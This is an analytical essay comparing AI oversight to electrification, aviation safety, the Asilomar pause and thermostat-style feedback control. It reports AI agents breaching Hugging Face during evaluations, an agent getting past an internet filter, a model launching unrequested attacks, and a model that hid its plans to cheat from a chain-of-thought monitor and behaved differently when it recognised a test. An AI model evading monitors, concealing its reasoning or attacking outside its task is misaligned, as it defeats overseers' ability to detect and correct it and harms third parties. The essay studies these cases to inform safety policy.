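Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they are not calling AI minor. They use the title phrase as a description of today's AI, a forecast and a recommendation about how to treat it. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which the gorilla comparison depends on.

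Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion comes last, and Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference split it in two. Individuals first learn to use the products, and then organisations, professions and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention need not speed up the last stage. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

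Their main evidence for slow diffusion comes from high-stakes decisions. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, and found that most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Safety is a major reason for the slow diffusion. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool did well in the company's own tests, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand their use only after the cars had driven safely at each earlier stage.

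Narayanan and Kapoor derive their safety policy from these stages. If harm comes from deployment rather than development, people have many chances to intervene before an invention hurts anyone. Against phishing, for example, they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, because a model unable to write deceptive emails would also be unable to write many honest ones. They also favour auditing and monitoring AI systems. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

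They call this general approach *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and adapt to it, including harm that nobody predicted. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and oppose drastic measures designed for superintelligence, which they think would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting AI to a few companies, for instance, would leave everybody dependent on the same few systems. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that this argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

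### Forty years of factory motors

The history behind the electricity comparison comes largely from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* recounts that electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet David (1990) found that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery. Both measures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

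The horsepower figures for American factories in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* show the same slow start. The shares below are calculated from them.

| Year | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | All factory power (thousand horsepower) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 494 | 10,988 | 4.5% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,062 | 25% |
| 1914 | 8,392 | 21,565 | 39% |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 28,397 | 55% |
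| 1929 | 33,844 | 41,122 | 82% |

Devine (1983) puts the 1929 share at about 78 per cent, 45 years after the first electric motor in a factory.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to every machine. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and no longer needed reinforced multi-storey buildings to keep everything close to the engine. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

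Individual firms benefited from electrification before the national statistics improved. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, finds that manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Average wages rose, but labour's share of income fell. The study links delays in electrification to electricity transmission and financial markets, which had to develop before many firms could adopt it.

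David was writing about computers, and in a longer version (David, 1989) he granted that the analogy has many limits if taken literally. It proved a good forecast, since American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Half of the explanation applies to AI. The IMF (2025) judges AI's contribution to productivity modest so far and expects its full potential to require new ways of organising work, as steam and electricity did. But factory owners also had to wait for power lines and pay for motors, whereas people can use AI on computers and phones they already own. That removes one source of delay, but reorganising work may still take a long time.

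### How fast AI is spreading

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because a person with access to a tool may hardly use it. They note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users, and that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. Their evidence on user numbers is now weaker, because Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Their point about how little people use these tools is harder to dismiss. According to a survey they cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

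Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than individuals, though still quickly by historical standards. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. That is about 6 percentage points a year, compared with about 3 for electric motors between 1914 and 1919, their fastest stretch before 1920 in the table. The comparison overstates AI's lead, because a firm can count as a user if it uses a chatbot for one task, while the motor figures measure the power that drove machinery.

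AI's effect on profits looks more like that of the electric motor in its early years. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that how fast AI changes things depends on the most aggressive adopters rather than on such averages. A hospital must approve and install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone, and the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second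 opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The gap between these figures is so large that the surveys probably asked about different things.

The AI Futures Project focuses mainly on adoption by governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies, which are lightly regulated and already skilled with their own tools. This forecast has held up well. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. This gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the real bottlenecks lie outside the technology. They concede in a footnote, however, that their whole thesis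 is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### A tool that acts

Unlike electricity, which does not look for ways around a fuse, an advanced AI might try to evade its controls. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and similar controls are useful for AI of roughly human ability, but doubts that they would hold against much more capable AI. Email filters work partly because nobody worries that the filter is helping the sender. An intelligence service, by contrast, must worry about the loyalty of its own staff as well as the security of its computers.

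The break-in at Hugging Face began during an evaluation, which counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that agents able to reach another company's servers were in effect already deployed, and that better isolation would have stopped them. That answer preserves their case for control, but it means control has to start during development.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, but this is now in doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interest, so these results do not refute the prediction, but they do show that skilled humans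 are not close to the limit of persuasion.

In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is continuous with past technologies. This seems right, because slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence of what a capable agent will do inside a company that has already adopted it.

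Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth, until more measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project responds with the example of Covid-19, which some people considered too speculative to prepare for in early 2020. That example doesn't show that most speculative risks turn out to be real, but waiting for better measurements is safe only if they arrive before the danger does. The astronomers had seven years before the possible impact in which to make theirs.

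### What aviation had to learn from

Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Airlines had resumed Comet flights after the first crash without knowing its cause. After the second, investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal failed from fatigue. Designers of later jets could use this result.

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their descent. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier, but United had not shared the warning outside the company. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports and has no power to punish pilots, and pilots who report honest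 mistakes get some protection from penalties.

Several conditions made it possible to learn from air crashes. A crash is terrible for those on board, but everyone else can still investigate it. Aircraft of one type fly the same way thousands of times, so a lesson from one aircraft applies to the rest. Flight recorders preserve the evidence, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of that type.

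AI meets the condition about evidence well, since developers can keep an agent's complete record and rerun the same model from the same point. A company can easily withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as an airline grounds an aircraft, but this is impossible once anyone can download the model's weights. AI does worse on comparability, because companies replace their models within months, while airliners of one type fly for decades, and a repair to one model may not carry over to the next. Lessons about test environments stay useful for longer because developers reuse the environments.

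AI developers could copy aviation most directly in how they report incidents. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. If other developers had learned of the first breach immediately, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own evaluations before July. This closely resembles what happened with United and TWA.

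Makrehchi proposes a test for whether such methods are enough. AI is still governable in the ordinary way if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, but it may not be if harm grows faster than oversight. In aviation, oversight has reduced harm over the long run, though not in every case. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in all, before regulators grounded the model worldwide.

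### Asilomar and the pauses of 2026

Genetic engineers tried to act before the first accident. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The following February, about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

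In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) writes that the measures worked and that everyone observed the moratorium. The second claim has better support. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, but the experiments may never have been as dangerous as Berg feared, and regulators later relaxed the rules. Asilomar shows that scientists can keep a pause, but not that the pause prevented a disaster.

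The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was unusually easy to keep. Most of the people who could do the experiments knew each other, and many depended on public grants that a government could withdraw. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique, and Genentech, the company that did most to commercialise it, did not open until 1976. The scientists gave up only a short list of experiments for less than a year, and they could see a practical way to make the work safer.

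AI companies partly tested this precedent in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

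Between these pauses, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither promise covered coordination within the industry, the step that resembles Asilomar. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

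The AI community is still small enough for an agreement like the one at Asilomar. Fewer companies can train the most capable models than there were laboratories at Asilomar, although some of them are in China and many of their employees have never met. The comparison fails on commercial pressure. In the last week of September, a day after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI did give up a release, so commercial pressure does not always prevail. But each company paused alone after its own failure and decided for itself when to resume, which is more like an airline grounding its fleet after a crash than what Berg and his colleagues did.

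The gap in immediacy between AI risks and the genetic engineering risks discussed at Asilomar has narrowed. According to Eden, a 2015 study by Katja Grace found that the Asilomar risks seemed "overwhelmingly immediate", whereas most estimates in 2015 put human-level AI at least fifteen years away. Developers in 2026 are dealing with agents that have already broken into real companies, which makes a joint pause easier to justify than it was then.

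### Small enough and slow enough

The aviation and Asilomar precedents, like resilience, depend on having time to respond. Aviation can learn from failures because people are still able to fix the next aircraft, and the scientists at Asilomar could design precautions before the danger materialized. RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI incidents grow more severe and spread more easily between systems. That is true as long as there is something left to recover, but incidents severe enough to rule out recovery have to be prevented.

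The failures of 2026 were small enough to learn from, but it is less clear that developers are learning quickly enough. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The early version may have lacked some of OpenAI's later fixes, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it attempts. Still, people who expect AI to become safer as aviation did should want that figure to fall from one model to the next.

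Small failures also tell us little about a system that would avoid them on purpose, as Russell fears a more capable one might. For the kinds of failure seen so far, the main question is whether developers can find and fix the cause before a more capable model repeats the failure on a larger scale. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months, while OpenAI's second pause came about two months after its first serious incident.

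## Symbolic analogies: AI as a system under feedback control

A developer uses feedback, as a thermostat does, when they find a fault in one model and fix it before the next model repeats it. People who want brakes, guardrails or an off-switch for AI assume that someone could steer it in roughly this way. This symbolic analogy holds only if the same feedback process can operate in AI development.

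### The parts of a thermostat

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, the *target value*. A *sensor* measures the air at 17 degrees, which leaves an *error* of 3 degrees. The *controller*, a switch or a small chip, turns the error into an instruction to heat, and the boiler, which is the *actuator*, carries it out. The *controlled system* is the room. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at 20 degrees the controller turns the boiler off.

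This is *negative feedback*, which shrinks deviations. *Positive feedback* enlarges them, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a faint hum becomes a howl.

A thermostat works without any information about why the room is cold, and responds in the same way to an open window and a frosty night. This is much of the analogy's appeal for AI, since nobody can list in advance every way in which an advanced system might go wrong. A regulator who could detect and correct deviations wouldn't need the list. Each part also has a plausible counterpart:

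| Part | In a heated room | In the oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target value | 20 degrees | An agreed limit, such as no attacks outside the assigned task |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Evaluations, monitoring, incident reports |
| Controller | Switch or chip | A company's managers, or a regulator |
| Actuator | Boiler | Retraining, a pause, withdrawal of a model |
| Controlled system | The room | A model, a company or the whole industry |

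The last row is a weak point. People who talk about controlling AI often shift from one model to the whole industry, and a regulator may learn little about an industry from a sensor that suits a model. The analogy is clear in Gentner's sense only once the speaker has specified which of the two is being controlled.

### From Wiener to Easton

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the study of control and communication *cybernetics*, from the Greek for a steersman. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) applied cybernetics to machines that learn. He argued that because "human action is a feedback action", being able to stop a machine does not help people who learn too late that they should.

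Wiener's medical example is locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but no longer signal their position, so the patient cannot stand. He also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In both cases the actuator works, but the information is missing. Wiener expected the same trouble from learning machines, because their designers no longer understand many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

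W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine in the 1940s that could return to a stable state after being disturbed. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked how many different responses a regulator needs. Soviet campaigners in the early 1950s condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", according to Maas's *AI is Like…*, and Soviet philosophers rejected its comparison between people and machines.

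In discussing symbolic analogies, Dunn cites the political scientist David Easton's *A Framework for Political Analysis* (1965). In Easton's model, citizens' demands and support flow into a political system, and the authorities turn them into decisions. The decisions change conditions outside the system, and the authorities learn of the effects. Easton thought that a political system could survive by changing its goals and institutions, rather than simply returning to a fixed setting as a thermostat does.

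Such an analogy can produce a testable prediction. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), reasoned that if voters have a preferred level of spending, they should ask for less once the government spends more. He found this pattern in American opinion on defence and other areas.

Yanow (1996), in *Ecologies of Technological Metaphors and the Theme of Control*, describes how theorists after the Second World War came to see an organisation as a device that gathers information and corrects its course. She thinks that a century of such metaphors expressed a wider worry about control. Her suspicion applies to AI as well, because a feedback diagram includes a controller whether or not anyone is doing that job, which can tempt readers to assume that someone is.

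### Guardrails, brakes and pacing

Common terms in AI policy draw on different parts of this diagram. A guardrail is a fixed barrier that needs no sensor, like a filter that blocks every request on a forbidden subject. A brake is an actuator, and it is useless without a driver who sees the obstacle. An off-switch is an actuator with only one setting. Pacing slows the controlled system so that the sensor and controller can keep up.

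In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei uses the analogy of pacing to ask companies to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He does not want them to stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* uses a car analogy instead, with a heading about why he wants to "hit the brakes", although the article explains that he is not proposing a shutdown.

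Amodei's plan specifies more parts of a feedback control system than most plans do. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would be the sensors, and limits agreed among companies would supply the target. The controller is the hard part, because rival companies, and later rival governments, would have to act as one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for the plan's premise, that the risk depends on what the people who build and govern AI choose to do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

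President Trump used the same vocabulary to oppose restraints on AI. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. A guardrail works without anyone's judgement, so a president would be a controller rather than a guardrail. He would need sensors to detect when to act and, because he had ruled out brakes, some other actuator.

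### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the best case for thinking about safety in terms of feedback. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whereas investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of failures that begins with a broken part or a careless operator. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 even though its legs, sensors and software all did what their designers had specified. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still some 40 metres up.

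Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with a diagram of the control loops, which include managers and regulators as well as machines. Analysts then ask how each control action could cause harm. The controller might fail to take it, take it when it is dangerous, take it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or not long enough. Analysts also ask whether the controller's model of the system is accurate. A controller with an inaccurate model can do harm while following its instructions perfectly, as the lander's software did by treating any jolt as a landing.

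This approach suits AI well because a language model has no mechanical part that can break. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved roughly as their training had encouraged them to, inside a test environment that failed to contain them, so looking for a broken component would not explain much. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of how a company might stop an AI agent on its own network from leaking confidential data. He found that it could identify causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. This result is useful but modest, because identifying more hazards does not show that the method reduces accidents.

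### A target and an honest sensor

The owner of a thermostat can specify the goal as a number, the desired temperature. Nobody has a comparable number for safe AI, so developers specify something narrower and hope that it is close enough. Wiener warned that if the rules of a war game do not match what a country wants, a machine trained on the game might follow a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

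People also disagree about the target. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Better measurement cannot settle this disagreement, just as a better thermometer cannot settle an argument between two people who want different temperatures. But a regulator may not need a complete target, because Leveson's method works with limits the system must not cross. Governments that disagree about how fast AI should advance could still agree that agents should not break into hospitals.

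Even an agreed limit needs a sensor to measure it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy. If officials steer by one measure of the money supply, banks and their customers can move into forms of money it leaves out. The popular form of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

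A boiler can raise a thermostat's reading only by heating the room, so the reading is hard to game. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including the equivalent of holding a match under the sensor. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They had one model read another's written reasoning and flag any plan to cheat on programming tasks, which worked well. They then penalised the monitored model during training for flagged plans. After enough of this training, it still cheated often but no longer wrote down that it meant to.

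Developers can protect such a sensor by keeping it out of training and using it only to inform people. This protection is partial, because a company that discards the models that fail a test and releases those that pass still selects for whatever makes a model pass, though more slowly than training would.

### Enough responses

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* concerns how many different responses a regulator has. Suppose six disturbances can hit a system, and the regulator sees which one has occurred and can choose between two responses. The letters stand for the outcomes.

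| Disturbance | Outcome with response 1 | Outcome with response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

The regulator can confine the outcomes to a, b and c by choosing response 1 for the first three disturbances and response 2 for the others. It cannot reduce them to two, because each outcome appears only once in each column. Two responses can therefore bring at most two disturbances to the same outcome, so six disturbances leave at least three outcomes. Reducing the outcomes to one would take at least six responses.

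An agency that can only fine a company or leave it alone is in a similar position. It would face stolen model weights, agents that attack outsiders, and chatbots that deceive their users. A fine would affect each of these problems differently, and often only slightly.

Ashby's law applies only when the same response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances. An off-switch doesn't meet that condition, because it brings every disturbance to the same outcome by stopping the system. A fuse protects a house in the same way, but leaves it without power. The law is therefore a good argument against expecting a few crude rules to keep AI both safe and useful, but not against shutdown as a last resort, provided that the switch works and somebody uses it in time.

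### Correction that comes too late

Wiener's own illustration of lateness is a driver who reacts to what his senses tell him only after the car has hit the wall. A small calculation shows that delay can do worse than waste a correction. Let *x*(*t*) be the deviation from the target at step *t*, and suppose that the controller subtracts 1.2 times the deviation it has just measured:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t*)

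It overcorrects slightly, but the deviation soon disappears. Now suppose that its measurement is one step old:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t*−1)

The table follows a deviation of 10 that appears at step 0, with no deviation before it.

| Step | Without delay | With one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.2 |
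| 6 | 0.00 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −10.1 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −25.5 |

At step 2 the delayed system is nearly on target, but the controller is still responding to the value of 10 it measured at step 1, so it pushes the system down to −14. Each swing is larger than the last, although the same controller works without the one-step delay.

A gentler controller would cope. With 0.5 in place of 1.2, the delayed system settles, and so it does for any value between 0 and 1. But this example is forgiving, because a deviation left alone stays the same size. Suppose instead that it multiplies by *a* at every step and that the correction has strength *k*:

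*x*(*t*+1) = *ax*(*t*) − *kx*(*t*−1)

For a deviation that grows, the system settles only if *k* is greater than *a* − 1 and less than 1. Once *a* reaches 2, no value of *k* satisfies both conditions. This simple kind of controller, acting on information one step old, therefore cannot contain a problem that doubles at every step, however strong or weak its corrections are.

This gives a precise reason for pacing, since slower progress lowers *a*. Evaluators who work inside a company shorten the delay. A controller that forecasts can do better than one that only reacts, which is a good reason for developers to predict a model's abilities before they train it.

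The delays are long in practice. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Developers can be slow to notice too. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its incident report. This is a case of Wiener's ataxia, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment but did not know that it needed to.

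### A room does not model its thermostat

Even with better sensors and quicker responses, feedback control of AI can fail because language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect". A room contains no model of its thermostat, so the air near the sensor is no warmer just because someone is taking a reading. When a language model changes its behaviour during a test, the sensor measures only its conduct under observation, and the measured error can be zero while the real deviation grows. Taking the same measurement more often does not correct this.

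Goodhart's law describes a milder, related problem. Training may happen to produce behaviour that fools a sensor, even if the system is unaware of the sensor. A system that recognises the sensor could fool it on the first attempt.

The political versions of the analogy are better than the thermostat at describing a system that can anticipate its controller. Banks have long studied their supervisors, and supervisors respond with surprise inspections, informants and evidence that the bank does not control. Developers can use similar methods, for instance by examining records of real use along with test results. So a system's ability to anticipate its controller does not rule out control, but engineers' guarantees about thermostats do not carry over to such a system.

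### The intelligence explosion and the reactor

Positive feedback poses another problem, because the controlled system may start to drive its own growth. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed the cleverest people could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

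People often compare AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, as Yudkowsky did in 2008. Neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, and each generation is *k* times the size of the one before. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, *k* = 0.98 leaves about 130 after 100 generations, while *k* = 1.02 produces about 7,200. A small change in *k* can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing until something intervenes.

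In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) works out a threshold of this kind for AI research. His reproduction number is the gain that an improvement in AI brings to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

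Only those knock-on effects fade, and AI as a whole can still advance quickly. Similarly, a reactor with *k* = 0.98 keeps running if an outside source keeps supplying neutrons. The number of neutrons settles at 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50, times what the source adds in each generation. For AI, the outside source is human researchers and new chips. Burtsev therefore warns that rapid progress does not prove self-amplification, and also that a system can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

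Although a delay in the correction makes a system harder to control, a delay in the growth itself makes it easier. In a uranium reactor, well under 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge seconds or more after the fission that caused them, but these slow the growth enough for operators to move the control rods, as long as *k* is barely above 1. With AI, the time needed to train and test a successor may help in the same way. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 2 and a development cycle of six months, the effects of an improvement cannot more than double every six months, no matter how much research a company does.

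In the simplest version of his model, pacing through less computing power and fewer staff slows everything down but doesn't change the reproduction number, so a research system above the threshold stays above it. An industry can also be above the threshold when no single company is. For example, if each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 more at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

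A brake's effect also depends on where it acts. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse, but it would not affect this feedback loop, because companies could still use an unreleased model to speed up work on the next one.

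### Whether AI research has passed the threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of where AI research stands. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

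- how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort produces
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms become more efficient

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and arrive at about 6.5. The second quantity, which nobody has measured well, would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

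Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, studies had not clearly found any productivity benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. It also covers only people's own tasks, and research needs computing power as well as labour.

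However, 9 per cent is an average over the period, and the benefit per point is probably rising, as Cunningham and colleagues accept. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain were only twofold, the same assumption would give 9 per cent a point. The calculation is fair evidence that AI research was not sustaining its own acceleration over the period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026.

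The laboratories' own measurements all show AI contributing more to AI research. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In September, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that Claude now "leads" about a quarter of the work of building its next models, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

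None of these figures measures the quantity in the condition. A company can hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little if the remaining work limits how fast the research goes. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes of equal cost, and that AI makes one of them free. The total cost halves, and further improvement in that process can't reduce it any more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

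They give several other reasons for doubt. Finding better algorithms may require ever larger experiments, and chips, power or money may run short. Automated researchers may soon use up the easy improvements. AI could also get rapidly better at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, but hardly any better at the rest of the economy's work. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Even if a machine could do all the research, each new idea might be harder to find than the last, and progress would then slow.

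Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, the median expert in one survey gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast and those in the survey could both be reasonable, since full automation need not accelerate growth.

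A randomised trial would provide better evidence. An AI company could assign some teams its newest model and others the previous one, give both groups the same computing power, and measure how much more research the first group completes for each additional point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they most want. Only the companies can run it, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would be well placed to check the result.

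## Fantasy analogies: imagined machines and future scenarios

Nobody has yet seen an AI build its own successor without human help, so anyone describing what would follow has to imagine it. Dunn's fantasy type covers all imaginary cases, from genies and imagined nuclear wars to accounts that assign dates to events in the next five years. People use a *fable* to warn about a kind of mistake, and a *thought experiment* to show that something is possible, usually in reply to someone who has called it impossible. A *scenario* describes a sequence of future events, and some scenario writers claim that events like these are likely.

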